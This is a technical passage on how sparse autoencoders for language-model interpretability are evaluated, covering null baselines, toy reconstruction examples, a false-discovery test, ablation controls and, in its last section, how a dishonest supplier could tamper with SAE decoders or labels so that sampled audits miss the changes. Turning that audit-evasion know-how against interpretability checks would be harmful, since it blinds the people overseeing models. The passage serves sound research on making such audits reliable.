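Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. Their headline comparison uses the best baseline for each task, so the 0.69 for probing and the 0.73 for editing come from different baselines. Across two models and three layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The remaining comparisons don't show that the scores are equal, because each SAE had only three seeds.

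The editing score averages two measures: whether the intended fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same. An edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second, averaging 0.5. On Llama 3 8B and at a later layer of Gemma, the fully trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53 and the baselines 0.48 to 0.52. The baselines came close there mainly because no SAE did much better than leaving the model unchanged.

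Scores also differ in which half of the SAE they test. Label and probing scores depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, so an SAE with random decoder directions but a trained encoder can do well on both. Editing also uses the decoder, and the score for random directions fell from 0.72 to 0.55.

The directions that had to stay near a random start scored 0.88 on labels, almost as high as the fully trained SAE's 0.90. However, the limit was a cosine similarity of 0.8, which allows a turn of 37 degrees, the angle between "medicine" and "poison" in the small dictionary used earlier. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a direction has practically no chance of reaching a given feature exactly, but the SAE could still have learned a good deal about the model without exact matches. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of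 about 0.02 with a given feature, and a turn of 37 degrees can raise this to about 0.6. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, the explained variance fell to 0.69 and the editing score to 0.68.

They present their work as a criticism of current evaluation, not of SAEs in general. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) accept that nearly random directions can score well, and they grade claims about features by strength. A successful probe supports the weak claim that the information is present in the activation. A claim about how the network computes its output requires an intervention and a measured change in behaviour. A label that fits well isn't enough, because the network may not use the feature it describes.

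*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) found that learned latents did better than random ones on the practical task of matching terms between different vocabularies, including medical ones. On the biomedical tasks, a random encoder with the same width and about the same average number of active latents scored 0.10 to 0.13 lower than the real SAE, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It also scored lower than the plain activations. The random encoder wasn't a perfect control, because 11 per cent of its latents were never active in a calibration sample.

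### When a wrong dictionary reconstructs better

A null case can show that a score is easy to achieve. Artificial data can test correctness directly, because the researcher who builds the activations knows the true directions.

A dictionary can have a lower reconstruction error and still be worse, as an example with two directions shows. Suppose "law" is $(1,0)$ and "medicine" is $(0,1)$. Half of all texts concern both subjects and have the activation $(1,1)$, a quarter concern only law, and a quarter only medicine. The SAE can use only one latent per text. With the true directions, it reconstructs the single-subject texts exactly but misses one subject in each mixed text, which gives a squared error of 1 on those texts and 0.5 on average.

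If the "medicine" direction is instead $(0.71, 0.71)$, halfway between the two subjects, the mixed texts and the law texts have no error. A text about medicine alone is reconstructed as $(0.5, 0.5)$ instead of $(0,1)$, a squared error of 0.5, but only a quarter of the texts are of this kind. The average error drops to 0.125, a quarter of the true dictionary's error. The label "medicine" would still score perfectly, since the latent is active on exactly the texts about medicine.

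Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found this effect in a larger artificial example with 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions. On average, 11 features were active at once, and some tended to occur together. An SAE limited to 11 active latents learned the true features, but one limited to five mixed them. The mixed SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features with the same limit of five. They also prove that when the limit is too low, the true dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it. In a smaller example, an SAE that started training at the correct solution drifted away from it.

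Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against the number of active latents, but such a plot could lead them to reject a method that found the true features. Nobody knows the right number of active latents for real models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing the number at which the dictionary directions are least similar to each other on average, since mixing features makes the directions more alike. This method found the right number in their artificial examples, and on Gemma 2 2B its choice coincided with the best probing scores. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too few active latents.

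Even with the correct number of latents, an SAE can explain most of the variance and still miss most of the true features. Korznikov and colleagues packed 3,200 artificial features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct total number of latents and the correct number active at once. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Three other types of SAE recovered almost none, although they explained about two thirds of the variance. With a more realistic mix of common and rare features, all four types explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones, so an auditor couldn't infer from the 71 per cent that an SAE had found a particular rare feature.

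### A false-discovery test for latents

With tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with any property by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, adapts a statistical method for limiting such false discoveries. For each latent, the method generates a decoy that has the same correlations with the other latents but carries no extra information about the property. A classifier then receives the latents and decoys together and assigns each a weight. The test statistic for latent $j$ is

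$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j| ,$$

where $\beta_j$ is the latent's weight and $\tilde\beta_j$ its decoy's. A latent with no information of its own should lose to its decoy as often as it wins. The number of decoys that win by at least some margin $t$ therefore estimates how many latents beat their decoys by that margin through luck. The method selects latents with $W_j \ge t$, using the smallest $t$ for which

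$$\frac{1 + \#\{W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{W_j \ge t\}} \le q ,$$

where $q$ is the share of false discoveries that the researcher accepts.

Enkhbayar applied this method to the 512 most active of 32,768 latents in an SAE for Pythia 70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. With $q = 0.1$, it selected 129 latents. The formula implies that at most 11 decoys won by as large a margin.

The guarantee limits false discoveries to 10 per cent on average over many uses of the method, so this particular list may contain more. The guarantee also assumes that the decoys follow the same distribution as the latents. Enkhbayar drew the decoys from a bell-shaped distribution, but the latents are often exactly zero, and one of the ten strongest discoveries was active on only about 5 per cent of the sentences.

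Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75 per cent of the tested latents are noise or spurious correlations. This doesn't follow, because a meaningful latent, such as one for Spanish surnames, should fail a test about film reviews. The test provides evidence that the selected latents carry information about sentiment, but it can't show that the model uses that information. It also doesn't use the decoder, so it would select the same latents even if someone changed every decoder direction.

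### What an intervention adds

To ablate a latent, a researcher subtracts its contribution from the activation and lets the model continue. If $g(h)$ is the output that follows from the activation $h$, the effect of latent $i$ is

$$g(h) - g(h - z_i d_i) .$$

Judging an attribution map by how plausible it looked did not test the model in this way. Unlike a label score, the formula includes the dictionary direction $d_i$, so ablation can reveal that the direction is wrong. In the example with the mixed "medicine" direction, ablating the latent on a text about medicine changes the activation from $(0,1)$ to $(-0.5, 0.5)$. The law coordinate changes as much as the medicine coordinate, although the text has nothing to do with law.

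The formula doesn't include the label, so renaming "poison" to "cooking" wouldn't change it. It also doesn't show which of two exact codes is right, because the ablation effects are real under both. For example, the small dictionary can rebuild the activation $(0.6, 0.8)$ from "poison" alone or from "law" and "medicine". If the output is the sum of the two coordinates, 1.4, then ablating "poison" in the first code lowers it by 1.4. In the second code, ablating "law" lowers it by 0.6 and ablating "medicine" lowers it by 0.8.

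Interventions also need a control, because almost any large change to an activation disturbs the model. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) compares 15 dictionaries for a model of galaxy images. At the planned strength, pushing activations along the chosen dictionary direction always worked better than pushing them equally far in a random direction, which succeeded 13.4 per cent of the time. Stronger pushes raised the random direction's apparent success to 48 per cent. For 13 of the 15 dictionaries, the chosen direction did worse than a much simpler one, the difference between two average activations.

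Interventions in language models have given some support to latents. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests whether an intervention affects the model's loss more on texts where a latent should matter than on other texts. Across 600 latents from two Pythia models, the overall score was 0.46, compared with 0.07 for controls that were active equally often.

The label can still misdescribe the effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, examined a latent in a small Qwen model whose strongest examples suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer", for phrases in which the model says it is an AI. Without intervention, 87.5 per cent of the answers to questions about the model's identity contained such a phrase. When they pushed the activation moderately along the latent's direction, the model instead wrote in the voice of a contemplative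 philosopher, though only a minority of the answers were fully coherent. With a stronger push, the disclaimers disappeared altogether. They also cite earlier work finding that latents whose activity fits a clear description rarely have an equally clear effect on the output.

A missing effect doesn't prove that a latent is unimportant either, since other latents may compensate. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three latents that they could suppress one at a time without harming the model's recipes or its instructions for changing a tyre. When they suppressed all three, 7 of 72 answers contained placeholder text in place of content. Random directions that distorted the activations equally produced placeholder text in only 6 of 2,400 answers.

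Ablation can also check whether matching latents from different training runs have the same effect. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests this for image models. At one layer of DINOv2, 208 of 512 strongly matched pairs failed, while none of 4,608 randomly rearranged pairs passed in any of the settings tested. Similar directions therefore make similar effects more likely but don't guarantee them.

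### Accuracy on ordinary data and resistance to an attacker

Most of these measurements are averages over ordinary inputs, without an adversary, so they can't show how an explanation holds up under attack. Accuracy and resistance to attack are separate properties. Ghorbani and colleagues' attack changed the gradient maps, but the maps correctly described the network's sensitivity both before and after. An SAE that gave every text the same code would explain nothing, even though no change to the input could alter that code.

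Random sampling can estimate the average quality of labels well, but it is unlikely to find a single altered one. Korznikov and colleagues scored the labels of 200 latents per SAE. If an attacker had changed one label among 73,728, a random sample of 200 would have a 0.27 per cent chance of including it. Even with 100 altered labels, the sample would miss all of them about three quarters of the time. An auditor worried about a particular topic would do better to test every latent that might respond to it.

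An attacker who knows which scores the auditor uses can also optimise for them. The tampered decoders of Ahlers and colleagues mostly kept their quality scores, and the crippled SAEs suggest that a supplier might have even more freedom. In those SAEs, every direction was held within 37 degrees of a random start, yet explained variance fell only from 0.85 to 0.79. A dishonest supplier could choose the starting directions instead of drawing them at random, though nobody has tested how much control that would give.

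Evidence of resistance to manipulation has to come from the worst case. It can be a proof that covers every change the attacker is allowed to make, such as the bound on how far a ReLU code can move, or a determined search for an attack by someone who knows the defence. A failed search is weaker evidence than a proof because a better attack may be found later, as happened with feature squeezing and MagNet. Attack experiments also need null cases, such as the synonyms that Li and colleagues used as a baseline.
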